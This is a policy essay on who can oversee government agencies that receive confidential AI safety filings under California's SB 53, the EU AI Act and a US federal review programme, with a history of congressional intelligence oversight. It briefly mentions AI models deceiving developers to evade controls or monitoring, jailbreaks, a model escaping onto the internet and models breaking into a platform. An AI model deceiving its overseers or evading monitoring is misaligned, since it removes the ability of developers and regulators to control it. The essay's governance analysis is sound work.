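# Oversight of government agencies that hold confidential AI safety information

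## Who receives confidential AI safety information, and who might check them

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now give governments a good deal of safety information that the public does not see. Laws require some of it, and developers supply the rest under a code of practice or a testing agreement. A confidential filing is safety information that a developer gives to a government body and that a law, an agreement or a security classification keeps from the public. The body that receives and keeps it is the holding agency.

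Citizens cannot check the agency's work in the usual way because they cannot read the confidential information its officials use to monitor the developer. This has led to interest in overseers, which are bodies outside the agency's chain of command, or independent within it, that are allowed to examine what the agency does.

These arrangements are recent. The European Union's AI regulator has received information from developers since August 2025, California enacted its reporting law in September 2025, and the White House ordered the current federal programme for reviewing unreleased models in June 2026.

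### What developers send

The most familiar filing is the incident report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition is narrow, covering harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if death or injury follows. The only incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially raise catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

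Developers that have signed the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Congress has passed no equivalent, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's review framework has no process for public incident reports.

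Developers also report on models that they have not released. A company may use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it to customers, and some models are never released. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's drafters removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements while the bill was before the legislature, and instead required confidential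 summaries to be sent to one state office.

The EU receives the fullest documents. Signatories of the code give the regulator a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, with no redactions except those national security law requires. In it the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The developer also includes its test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. A rival would find much of this valuable. Developers publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

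Finally, developers let officials use their models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a federal testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Unlike the filings, testing produces new information. This matters for oversight because part of the secret file is then the agency's own work, which the developer may never see.

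### The holding agencies

The US centre that ran those evaluations, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, has the leading technical role in the newer programme under Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider group of trusted partners receives them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency wants access to "all" models, although its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

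In California, companies send filings under SB 53 to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. In the EU, filings on general-purpose models under the AI Act go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. Other agencies will
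 receive similar filings. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, notes that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Three kinds of secrecy

People call all of this material confidential, but three separate legal grounds lie behind the word, and each lets in different readers.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, so that competitors don't get them. An outsider bound to confidentiality, such as an auditor or a judge, can therefore examine the information without destroying its secrecy. The company can always consent to disclosure, because the secret belongs to it. Nondisclosure terms in a testing agreement serve much the same purpose, though their scope depends on what the two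 sides agreed.

Public-records laws entitle members of the public to request an agency's documents. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public-records law, but this exemption does not by itself stop legislators or auditors from reading them. SB 53 expressly permits Cal OES to pass incident reports to the Legislature, though that permission does not settle whether Cal OES must do so.

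Classification is the strictest of the three. When the executive branch decides that disclosure would damage national security, a reader ordinarily needs a security clearance and an official need to know. That excludes nearly all outside experts and can exclude the developer. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a classified test of models' hacking abilities and leaves officials to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but acknowledges that the secrecy has a purpose, since an open benchmark would help adversaries work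 out which exploits the government can detect.

A single file may be protected in three ways. When officials test a developer's source code in a classified facility, the code is a trade secret, it is part of a classified record, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. An overseer who can get past one of these barriers may still be blocked by another.

Some secrecy has no stated legal basis. The White House settled its framework for reviewing models in August 2026 and showed it to selected companies, whose representatives could not photograph the text, Axios reported. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) could not establish whether the White House withheld the framework for national security reasons or to avoid outside comment. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,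 2026), so outsiders could not see the rules or the filings.

### Delegation, neglect and misuse

Ziosi and colleagues write that under the Californian approach, developers manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the developers' claims. The public delegates this verification to those bodies and does none itself.

People often rely on agencies to inspect things for them, such as aircraft. But they normally judge an agency by comparing what it did with what it knew, and when filings are confidential, outsiders can't see what it knew. After a disaster, officials can say they had no warning, and nobody outside the agency can contradict them. If there has been no disaster, outsiders can't tell an agency whose staff have read 40 alarming files and dealt with each from one whose staff have read none. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals, vehicle safety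 and environmental permits, where some mix of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records lets courts, journalists or independent experts reconstruct a decision later.

Two failures can go unseen under these conditions. One is neglect, where someone files a warning but nobody with authority acts on it. The other is misuse, where officials use the information to favour, punish or pressure a company.

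An agency can neglect a report without bad intent, because it has too few staff or because the report is too technical for the person who opens it. The law may also not require anyone to read what the agency receives. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but the same section does not require it to review the internal-use summaries. This does not show that the summaries go unread.

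Suspicions of misuse already exist. In June 2026 the US government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which, as Forlini put it, effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. As far as is known, officials did not use Anthropic's own filing against it, and the bad motive remains a conjecture. Only someone who could read the government's file could confirm the suspicion or clear the officials. Officials might also favour some companies over others. Under the executive order, they help to choose the trusted partners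 that get early access to powerful models, and Hickok fears that the administration will use the programme to make winners and losers.

Neglect is probably harder to catch than misuse. Misuse usually harms someone, and a company that has lost a product or a contract has lawyers and a reason to complain. Favouritism is an exception, since the rivals it harms may never learn of it. When an agency neglects a warning, it issues no decision or letter, and the developer is often the only outsider who knows about the warning. The developer has little reason to protest being left alone.

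### A hypothetical case: the unanswered warning

Suppose that a developer has trained a model and uses it only inside the company. The developer's tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks with very little human help. The developer reports this to the holding agency in a confidential filing, accurately and on time. An analyst there reads the filing and sends a memo to the agency's head, who does nothing for months. Nobody questions the developer, government evaluators do not test the model, and other agencies hear nothing. The developer keeps using the model, and no harm has occurred yet.

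Most existing channels do not cover this case, and California's internal-use summary fits best. Without harm or deception by the model, there is no critical safety incident to report in California. The European Model Report is due when a developer puts a model on the market, and the federal programme focuses on models that a developer plans to release.

The head's silence may also be defensible. The head may have judged the company's safeguards sufficient, lacked the legal power to demand changes, or settled the matter by telephone without keeping a record. Alternatively, the memo may have sat in a queue, or the head may have wanted to spare a favoured company some trouble, which would be misuse rather than neglect. These cases look the same from outside, so an overseer would need to find out which one had occurred, ideally before someone stole the model or it broke into a hospital's network.

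### Three families of overseer and five powers

Three groups might check an agency that holds confidential AI safety information. Legislators write the agency's governing law and approve its funding, and they usually handle secret matters through committees. Inspectors general and public auditors examine how an agency works. In the United States, an inspector general sits inside the agency and reports to both its head and Congress, while the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies from outside on Congress's behalf. Judges decide disputes and applications, sometimes in secret. For example, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) rules on surveillance requests and usually hears only from the government.

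An overseer's effectiveness depends less on its title than on five powers: to be notified, to inspect, to question, to publish and to compel a remedy.

A reporting duty legally obliges an agency to inform its overseer without waiting for a request. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, records one such duty. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. That report would not include the unanswered warning, because no incident took place.

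To inspect an agency, an overseer needs an access right, meaning the legal power to see the agency's records, systems or staff without its consent. An overseer with that right could find the filing and the analyst's memo. These papers might show that the memo reached the agency head's office but not why nothing followed. To learn why, the overseer also needs the power to ask questions that officials must answer.

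An overseer with the power to publish could tell the public that a serious warning had gone unanswered for months, without naming the company or giving any technical details. This power matters most when the agency itself is limited in what it can say publicly. Hickok cites news reports that the administration asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments. An overseer with an independent right to publish would not need the administration's permission.

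To compel a remedy is to order the agency to do something, such as decide on the warning by a fixed date, or to stop doing something, such as sharing a company's filing with its competitor. This is different from the agency's own power over developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that since August 2, 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and model access from companies and fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover. Those powers would not let anyone force the AI Office to act if it ignored a warning.

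The powers also depend on one another. If an overseer had full access but the agency had no duty to report to it, the overseer would have to guess that the analyst's memo existed before asking to see it. An overseer that relied on the agency's reports alone would learn of the memo only if the agency's head, whose conduct was in question, chose to mention it.

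## Two views against special overseers

Some people object to giving special overseers access to confidential AI safety information. Some would keep the information inside the executive branch, under officials who answer to the president. Others would publish it, because they think only the public can hold an agency to account. Few people in the 2026 American debate hold either view without qualification, but anyone who wants legislators, inspectors or judges to read confidential filings has to answer the arguments for both.

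### Keeping the information inside the executive

White House officials have offered only partial defences of their secrecy. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said that the administration was not going to "broadcast" unclassified things "to everyone". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported two unattributed defences, national security and the framework's evolving nature. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked for its reasons. A fuller case for secrecy must also draw on court filings and on what developers say about confidentiality.

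The first argument against special overseers is that they could leak confidential information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes what the members of that association of AI developers tell one another in confidence, including jailbreaks and other ways past a model's safeguards. A thief could exploit each flaw until the developers fixed it, and each new reader is one more person for a foreign intelligence service to bribe or hack. If each of *n* readers independently has a probability *p* of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, the risk is about 10% for ten readers and about 40% for 50.

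Those numbers are only illustrative, and the same formula can work against the argument. Suppose 200 officials and contractors already read the file, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it. The risk of a leak is then about 18.1%. Adding eight readers, the number in Congress's Gang of Eight, raises it to about 18.8%. A few overseers increase the risk proportionally much more when very few people already have access.

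Supporters also argue that companies disclose more to a small, trusted circle. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks under an arrangement that protects confidentiality and intellectual property. Competitors would probably share much less without it. But this evidence concerns sharing between companies, and doesn't show whether a company would tell a government less because an auditor might also read the file. The worry is most serious in a voluntary programme, which a company can leave. SB 53 requires large developers to file their summaries regardless, though they could include as little detail as the law allows.

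Another argument against special overseers is that they could slow the response to an emergency. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) quotes the director, Sean Cairncross, calling for a "flexible, adaptable structure" for sharing information with industry. Cairncross predicted that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of completion. He was discussing the regulation of AI companies, not overseers, but his concern about speed also applies to some overseers, because officials dealing with a model that has escaped onto the internet can't wait for a committee to meet. That is a good reason not to make officials seek an overseer's permission, but they could still tell the overseer a few days later.

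The constitutional argument is that the president answers for the executive branch. Voters elect the president, who can direct agency heads and usually dismiss them. If an independent body has approved an agency's handling of a warning, the president can share the blame with people nobody elected. Supporters also say the law already provides checks. Congress can subpoena documents, federal departments have inspectors general, and anyone can sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

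### Executive privilege

Even where those checks exist, the president may invoke executive privilege, a power to withhold certain information from Congress, the courts and the public. It rests on the separation of powers and on the idea that advisers speak less frankly when they expect outsiders to read their advice. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized the privilege but held that it was not absolute, and ordered President Nixon to hand over tapes needed for a criminal trial.

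One form of the privilege, the presidential communications privilege, covers documents "that reflect presidential decisionmaking and deliberations", in the words of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington. It can cover final documents as well as drafts. A weaker form, the deliberative process privilege, extends to ordinary agencies. It protects the advice that officials exchange before a decision, but generally not the decision itself.

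The executive branch reads the presidential privilege broadly. In a records dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union, the U.S. government (2026) has invoked it for a Justice Department memorandum on the legality of military action. In *Council on American-Islamic Relations*, another records case, the Department of Homeland Security used it to withhold an entire report that an executive order had required.

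The White House's AI framework also came from an executive order, and a similar dispute has begun over it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework and related records in August 2026 and sued in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's October 30 response, in which it withheld all 60 pages that officials had found. The government cited presidential communications, deliberative process, national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds. It said, for instance, that the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists.

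Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed a separate request. He told Mitchell that the agencies concerned "do not have executive privilege" and that final decisions like this one are public records. This is too broad if an agency wrote a document for the president's use. It is more persuasive for a finished framework that officials have already shown to companies, which is hard to describe as private advice. Even if Hammond won that argument, the text might remain secret because the government also withheld it on national security grounds. That claim seems to conflict with the official's August remark about unclassified things, although officials may have classified the framework later.

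FOIA's exemptions do not entitle an agency to withhold information from Congress. Executive privilege might allow it to, and the two branches usually settle such disputes by negotiating rather than through a court ruling.

In the hypothetical case of the unanswered warning, the privilege would probably not cover the developer's filing, because it is a company's report and not advice to the president. The analyst's memo is closer to protected advice. If the agency's head then asked the White House what to do, that exchange would have the strongest claim to protection. An overseer might therefore obtain the warning but be unable to learn why nobody acted on it.

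### Whether the executive can detect its own neglect

The executive could discover the neglected memo itself if someone above the agency's head was looking, and the White House has been gathering more information. In October 2026 its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, assigned a senior defence official to build a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". In the hypothetical case, though, the company reported on time and the government caused the delay.

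PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes another channel, in which officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, by then called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This might help the president's staff notice a file that the department had ignored, but it would not help if the White House was ignoring the file. It could also make the centre's staff less willing to contradict the people they now report to.

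Elections do not fill this gap, because voters can punish a president for neglect only if they learn of it, and a president who has ignored a warning has as much reason as an agency head to hide the neglect. The argument from presidential responsibility works well for decisions that people can see, but is weakest for a decision not to act on a secret document.

The Protect Democracy case tests whether ordinary lawsuits are enough. The group's *Complaint* (2026) asked for expedited disclosure, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. The government still took 12 weeks from the original request to refuse it. Under the executive order, the government may have an unreleased model for up to 30 days, so it could have finished reviewing a model submitted on the day of the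 request nearly eight weeks before it answered. A court may still order disclosure. But Protect Democracy knew that a framework existed, whereas no requester or congressional committee would know to ask for the analyst's memo. An inspector general could at least open an audit without a tip.

### Publishing instead of appointing overseers

Supporters of publication doubt that another overseer with access to secrets would help. A senator who reads in a classified file that officials ignored a warning cannot tell voters, or ask an uncleared scientist what the warning means. At the next election, voters cannot tell whether the senator even read the file. Overseers who depend on an agency's staff to explain its secrets may also adopt the staff's views of what is dangerous and what is reasonable. Meanwhile, the agency can announce that overseers have reviewed its work. Supporters of publication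 argue that this makes a weak overseer worse than none, because the announcement reassures the public and people stop asking what the agency is doing.

Civil-liberties groups add that much official secrecy is unnecessary. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Classifieds* states that the United States "classifies far too many secrets". If that is right, an overseer who accepts every classification marking will spend much of their time protecting information that should be public.

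Market-oriented critics instead object that secret rules favour the companies that know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* argues that a country cannot win a race by telling only some competitors the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models.

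Publishing a list of trusted partners has an advantage over relying on an overseer, because rival companies would study the list closely at their own expense. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical abuse in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the Democrats. If the list were public, the Democrats would object the same day, while a cleared legislator who saw it in secret would have to object in secret.

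Most of these critics want more than publication. The Center for American Progress also calls for judicial review and possible congressional overrides of government restrictions on models. On July 31, 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked Congress to investigate and to consider independent oversight of AI development. In September a coalition of left- and right-leaning groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president to publish the review framework. The coalition accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions but wanted Congress to have full access.

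### Information that would help an attacker

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute separates the government's rules from its tests, which lets him argue for openness without calling for working jailbreaks to be published. He told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". In a letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), some senators proposed a similar division, asking the administration to explain its policy on model access in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

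The division is sensible, but published rules would not reveal the unanswered warning. The rules might require the agency to answer a serious filing within 30 days, and the public would still not know whether it had. The agency could also publish a log giving the date of each filing and decision, without technical details. The public could then see if a filing had waited six months. But someone with access to the files would have to check the log against them for omissions, so supporters of publication still need an overseer for at least that task.

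A log could also help a thief, because so few companies train the most capable models that an entry reading "serious cyber capability, unreleased model" might be enough to work out where to look. Delaying disclosure would help with a software flaw, which the developer could repair before the agency disclosed it, but would help less with a dangerous ability that the model still had a year later.

The law also has to require publication if people are going to rely on it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop its public reports. The order came amid concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That may have been a good reason to withhold particular findings, but the episode also shows how easily officials can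 stop publication when the law doesn't require it.

### The questions in dispute

People who want legislators, inspectors general or judges to read confidential filings disagree with one or both camps on four questions.

- **Does existing law suffice?** Defenders of executive-only handling point to subpoenas, inspectors and lawsuits. Advocates of special overseers reply that most of these depend on an outsider knowing what to ask for, and that an agency should have to report certain things unprompted. The answer turns on what the present laws let each overseer see, which differs between Washington, the American states and the EU.

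- **Can the executive remove the overseer?** Those who stress the president's responsibility think that it should be able to, at least for officials within the executive branch. Supporters of publication expect an official who can lose the job to stay quiet. The case for inspectors general is only as good as their protection against dismissal and obstruction, while legislators and judges are harder to remove but can still be refused documents.

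- **Would overseers understand the material?** OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of advanced models because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. A similar doubt applies to a congressional committee or a court. Supporters of publication would let any researcher in the world examine the evidence, but researchers cannot examine the parts that stay secret. Overseers would need technical staff of their own, or cleared experts who do not work for the agency.

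- **Does wider access cause leaks, or make companies less candid?** The arithmetic of readers and risks cannot settle this, because nobody knows the true probabilities and they surely differ from person to person. The record of earlier overseers is better evidence. The two sides would also count differently: if a leak revealed that an agency had ignored a warning, and gave away nothing that an attacker could use, many supporters of publication would call it a success.

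## The case for legislators, and the record of the intelligence committees

The case for letting legislators read confidential filings starts with their independence. Voters choose members of Congress and the president can't dismiss them, so they can ask an agency head awkward questions without risking their jobs. Members of both parties sit on the committees, and the party out of power usually has a reason to look for neglect. Congress also sets the agency's budget and can rewrite the law it works under. If a warning went unanswered because no law required an answer, Congress could pass one, while an inspector could only recommend it.

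Legislators also have weaknesses as overseers. They have many other duties, and those in the president's party may not want to find problems. Congress has 80 years of experience with this kind of oversight, first of nuclear energy and then of the intelligence agencies, with uneven results.

### From atomic energy to intelligence

In 1946 Congress put nuclear technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), scholars have called the committee the most powerful in the history of Congress. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase that Congress later used for the intelligence agencies. The committee had about 20 staff at a time when most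 others could hire only four professionals and six clerks, and it could call on the commission's experts.

The committee also learned of decisions before the commission made them. From 1951 the commission had to submit certain proposals, such as sharing restricted data with another country, to the committee and wait 30 days so that Congress could block them. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress could not copy that power today. But the committee seldom needed the veto, because the commission usually consulted it first.

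The arrangement left other legislators uninformed. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he became a member of the joint committee in 1971. The scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal observed in 1961 that the committee and the executive settled many important questions by negotiating with each other, without public debate.

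The committee's members also shared the mission of developing nuclear power, which made them effective but also made them poor judges of its dangers. By 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the following year. An AI committee could likewise become a poor judge of AI's dangers if its members cared mainly about beating China.

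Oversight of intelligence began much more loosely, with a few senior legislators informally monitoring the CIA for decades and asking it little. In 1974 Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which required the president to approve each covert action personally and report it to several committees. The next year the Senate set up a temporary committee under Frank Church to investigate assassination plots and domestic spying. The Ford White House resisted. The National Security Archive's *Church Committee Faced White House Attempts to Curb CIA Probe* describes how the White House made the CIA seek the president's approval for its proposed replies to Congress.

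The Church Committee dropped three chapters from its published report at the agencies' request, but the U.S. Senate kept complete versions in a classified report that any senator could read. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Cipher Brief recounts that senators consulted the White House and the CIA on successive drafts of the resolution creating the Senate committee, so the agencies had a say in the design of their own overseer.

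### The National Security Act procedure

The present rules are in sections 3091 to 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. The first, *General Congressional oversight provisions*, makes the president responsible for keeping both intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, including significant ones that the agencies are planning. The president must also report illegal activities promptly. Under the same section, an agency does not need the committees' approval to begin an activity, and nothing in the law lets officials withhold information from the committees merely because it is classified.

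Under Section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, agency heads must report significant intelligence failures in writing, with the relevant facts and an explanation of why the failure matters. They must also give either committee any material it requests for its work. The requirement to report failures is the closest the procedure comes to a duty to report neglect, but the officials who failed may also be the ones who decide whether the failure was significant.

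Agencies must perform these duties "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. Congress has never clarified this wording, so officials can read it as permission to limit what they tell the committees, while legislators can answer that section 3091 rules out secrecy as an excuse.

Covert action, an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role, has stricter rules. Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, requires the president to first sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first, but must make a record at the time and produce the written finding within 48 hours. The finding must name the agencies taking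 part and can't authorize anything illegal or approve an action after the fact. Congress added the ban on retroactive approval in 1991, after President Reagan signed a finding to cover an arms shipment to Iran that had already taken place.

The president must then report the finding to the committees in writing before the action begins. This rule has two exceptions. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, who are the four party leaders in Congress and the chairs and ranking minority members of the two intelligence committees. The president may also tell nobody in advance.

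| Type of notice | Who learns before the action begins | What the full committees receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Both intelligence committees | The finding |
| Limited | The Gang of Eight, and any other congressional leaders the president adds | Word that the leaders have received a finding, and a general description of it |
| None in advance | Nobody in Congress | Full information "in a timely fashion", with the reasons for the delay |

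Congress enacted many of the rules in the second row in 2010. The president must now give the Gang of Eight written reasons for limiting access to a finding. Within 180 days, the president must either give every committee member access or send the eight a new statement of reasons. The president can renew that statement every 180 days indefinitely, so in principle the full committees might never see the finding. The White House must also record which members it told and when, but it does not have to record what it told them.

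The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) traces the limited notification procedure to 1980, when President Carter told nobody in Congress before the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that presidents worried about leaks could at least tell a few members. The sponsors expected the eight members to decide when to tell their colleagues. The committees do not appear to have written rules for this, and participants said that the executive branch had insisted on whatever procedures existed.

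Presidents have defended this discretion. According to William Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, President George H. W. Bush vetoed an intelligence bill in 1990 because of its changes to covert action, and signed a nearly identical one ten months later. In 2009 the House committee voted to take control of limited briefings away from the president. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the Senate's milder changes.

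### Money, classified annexes and subpoenas

Since the committees can't veto an operation, their main power is over money. An agency may generally spend on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorized the spending, and may spend nothing on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. To avoid revealing programmes in a public bill, the committees put the amounts and their instructions in a classified annex, which legislators read in a secure room. The public act gives the annex's spending schedule legal force by referring to it.

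Control through the budget is slow, however. The CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a reserve fund, which Congress refills each year, and doesn't need permission for each withdrawal. A short operation may be over before the committees next vote on the fund. Congress can also weaken its own control. In January 2018 the Senate committee's leaders warned that an exemption in a spending bill would let agencies move money into programmes that legislators had refused to fund. Senator Mark Warner told The Intercept (2018) that the committee would then have no ability "to say time out".

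Committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses. If an official refuses, the full House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt, but it then has to enforce the vote in one of three ways:

- It can ask the Justice Department to prosecute. The department answers to the president, and does not prosecute officials who withhold documents because the president has claimed executive privilege.
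- It can sue, which takes time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed President George W. Bush's former counsel Harriet Miers in 2007 and won in a trial court in 2008, but the two sides did not settle until March 2009, when Bush had left office. The Senate is worse placed, because the statute that lets it sue over subpoenas exempts most federal officials acting in their official capacity.
- It can send its own officers to arrest the person, which neither chamber has done since 1935.

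A subpoena is still useful because defying one attracts publicity, and many officials prefer to bargain. But a committee can issue one only if its chair or a majority of its members is willing.

### Briefings on warrantless surveillance

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a warrant. On October 25, White House officials and the agency's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. The agency later counted 17 briefings for legislators and their staff before the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, yet nearly all members of Congress had known nothing about it. The Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, estimated that 96 of 100 senators, including 13 of the 15 on the intelligence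 committee, first learned of it from the newspaper (*Reid Statement on Administration Consultation on Secret Surveillance Program*, 2005).

The legal basis for such narrow briefings was doubtful. *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) points out that no statute provides for briefing only the four committee leaders. The law let the president limit notice of covert actions to the Gang of Eight, but it defined covert action to exclude activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. Surveillance seems to fit that exclusion, and the ordinary duty to inform the full committees would then apply. The administration's best reply was the qualification about exceptionally sensitive matters.

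Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003 and wrote a letter by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult staff or counsel on his own, and therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" (quoted in Media Matters, 2006).

When Rockefeller released the letter in 2005, Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that senators have "significant tools" and that Rockefeller was "feigning helplessness", according to The Washington Times (2005). The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying* reported that Roberts also said he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in almost three years.

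Roberts was partly right. Rockefeller could have pressed the president in person or told the Senate in a speech, for which the Constitution protects members from prosecution. But a speech would have exposed a programme that he did not feel able to judge. Cutting the programme's funding would have required other members' votes, and Rockefeller said in a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *AG, VP Issue Statements on Legal Underpinnings of Electronic Surveillance Program* that the administration had forbidden briefed members to share any information with colleagues. He added that officials never gave the briefed members a chance to approve or disapprove the programme.

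The administration could also choose what the leaders heard, as a briefing in March 2004 shows. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that parts of the programme lacked a legal basis, and the acting attorney general was refusing to recertify it. The White House called an emergency meeting of eight congressional leaders and invited nobody from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders' consensus was to continue. Nancy Pelosi, Tom Daschle and Rockefeller, who all attended, denied that there was any consensus, and the only notes to have surfaced were Gonzales's own.

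Legislators struggled to examine the programme even after the press had exposed it. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in February 2006 Roberts put off a vote on Rockefeller's motion to investigate while he negotiated with the administration. That May, the White House agreed to brief the full committees. In June 2007, after 18 months and at least nine formal requests, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2007) issued a subpoena over the surveillance. Congress rewrote the law in 2008 and permitted much of what the president had begun without its approval.

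The 2010 amendments would have helped only a little. If they had applied, the other committee members would have known that their leaders were keeping something from them and could have pressed for access. But the amendments apply to covert actions, and they do not entitle a briefed member to bring a lawyer or an engineer.

### Briefings on CIA interrogation

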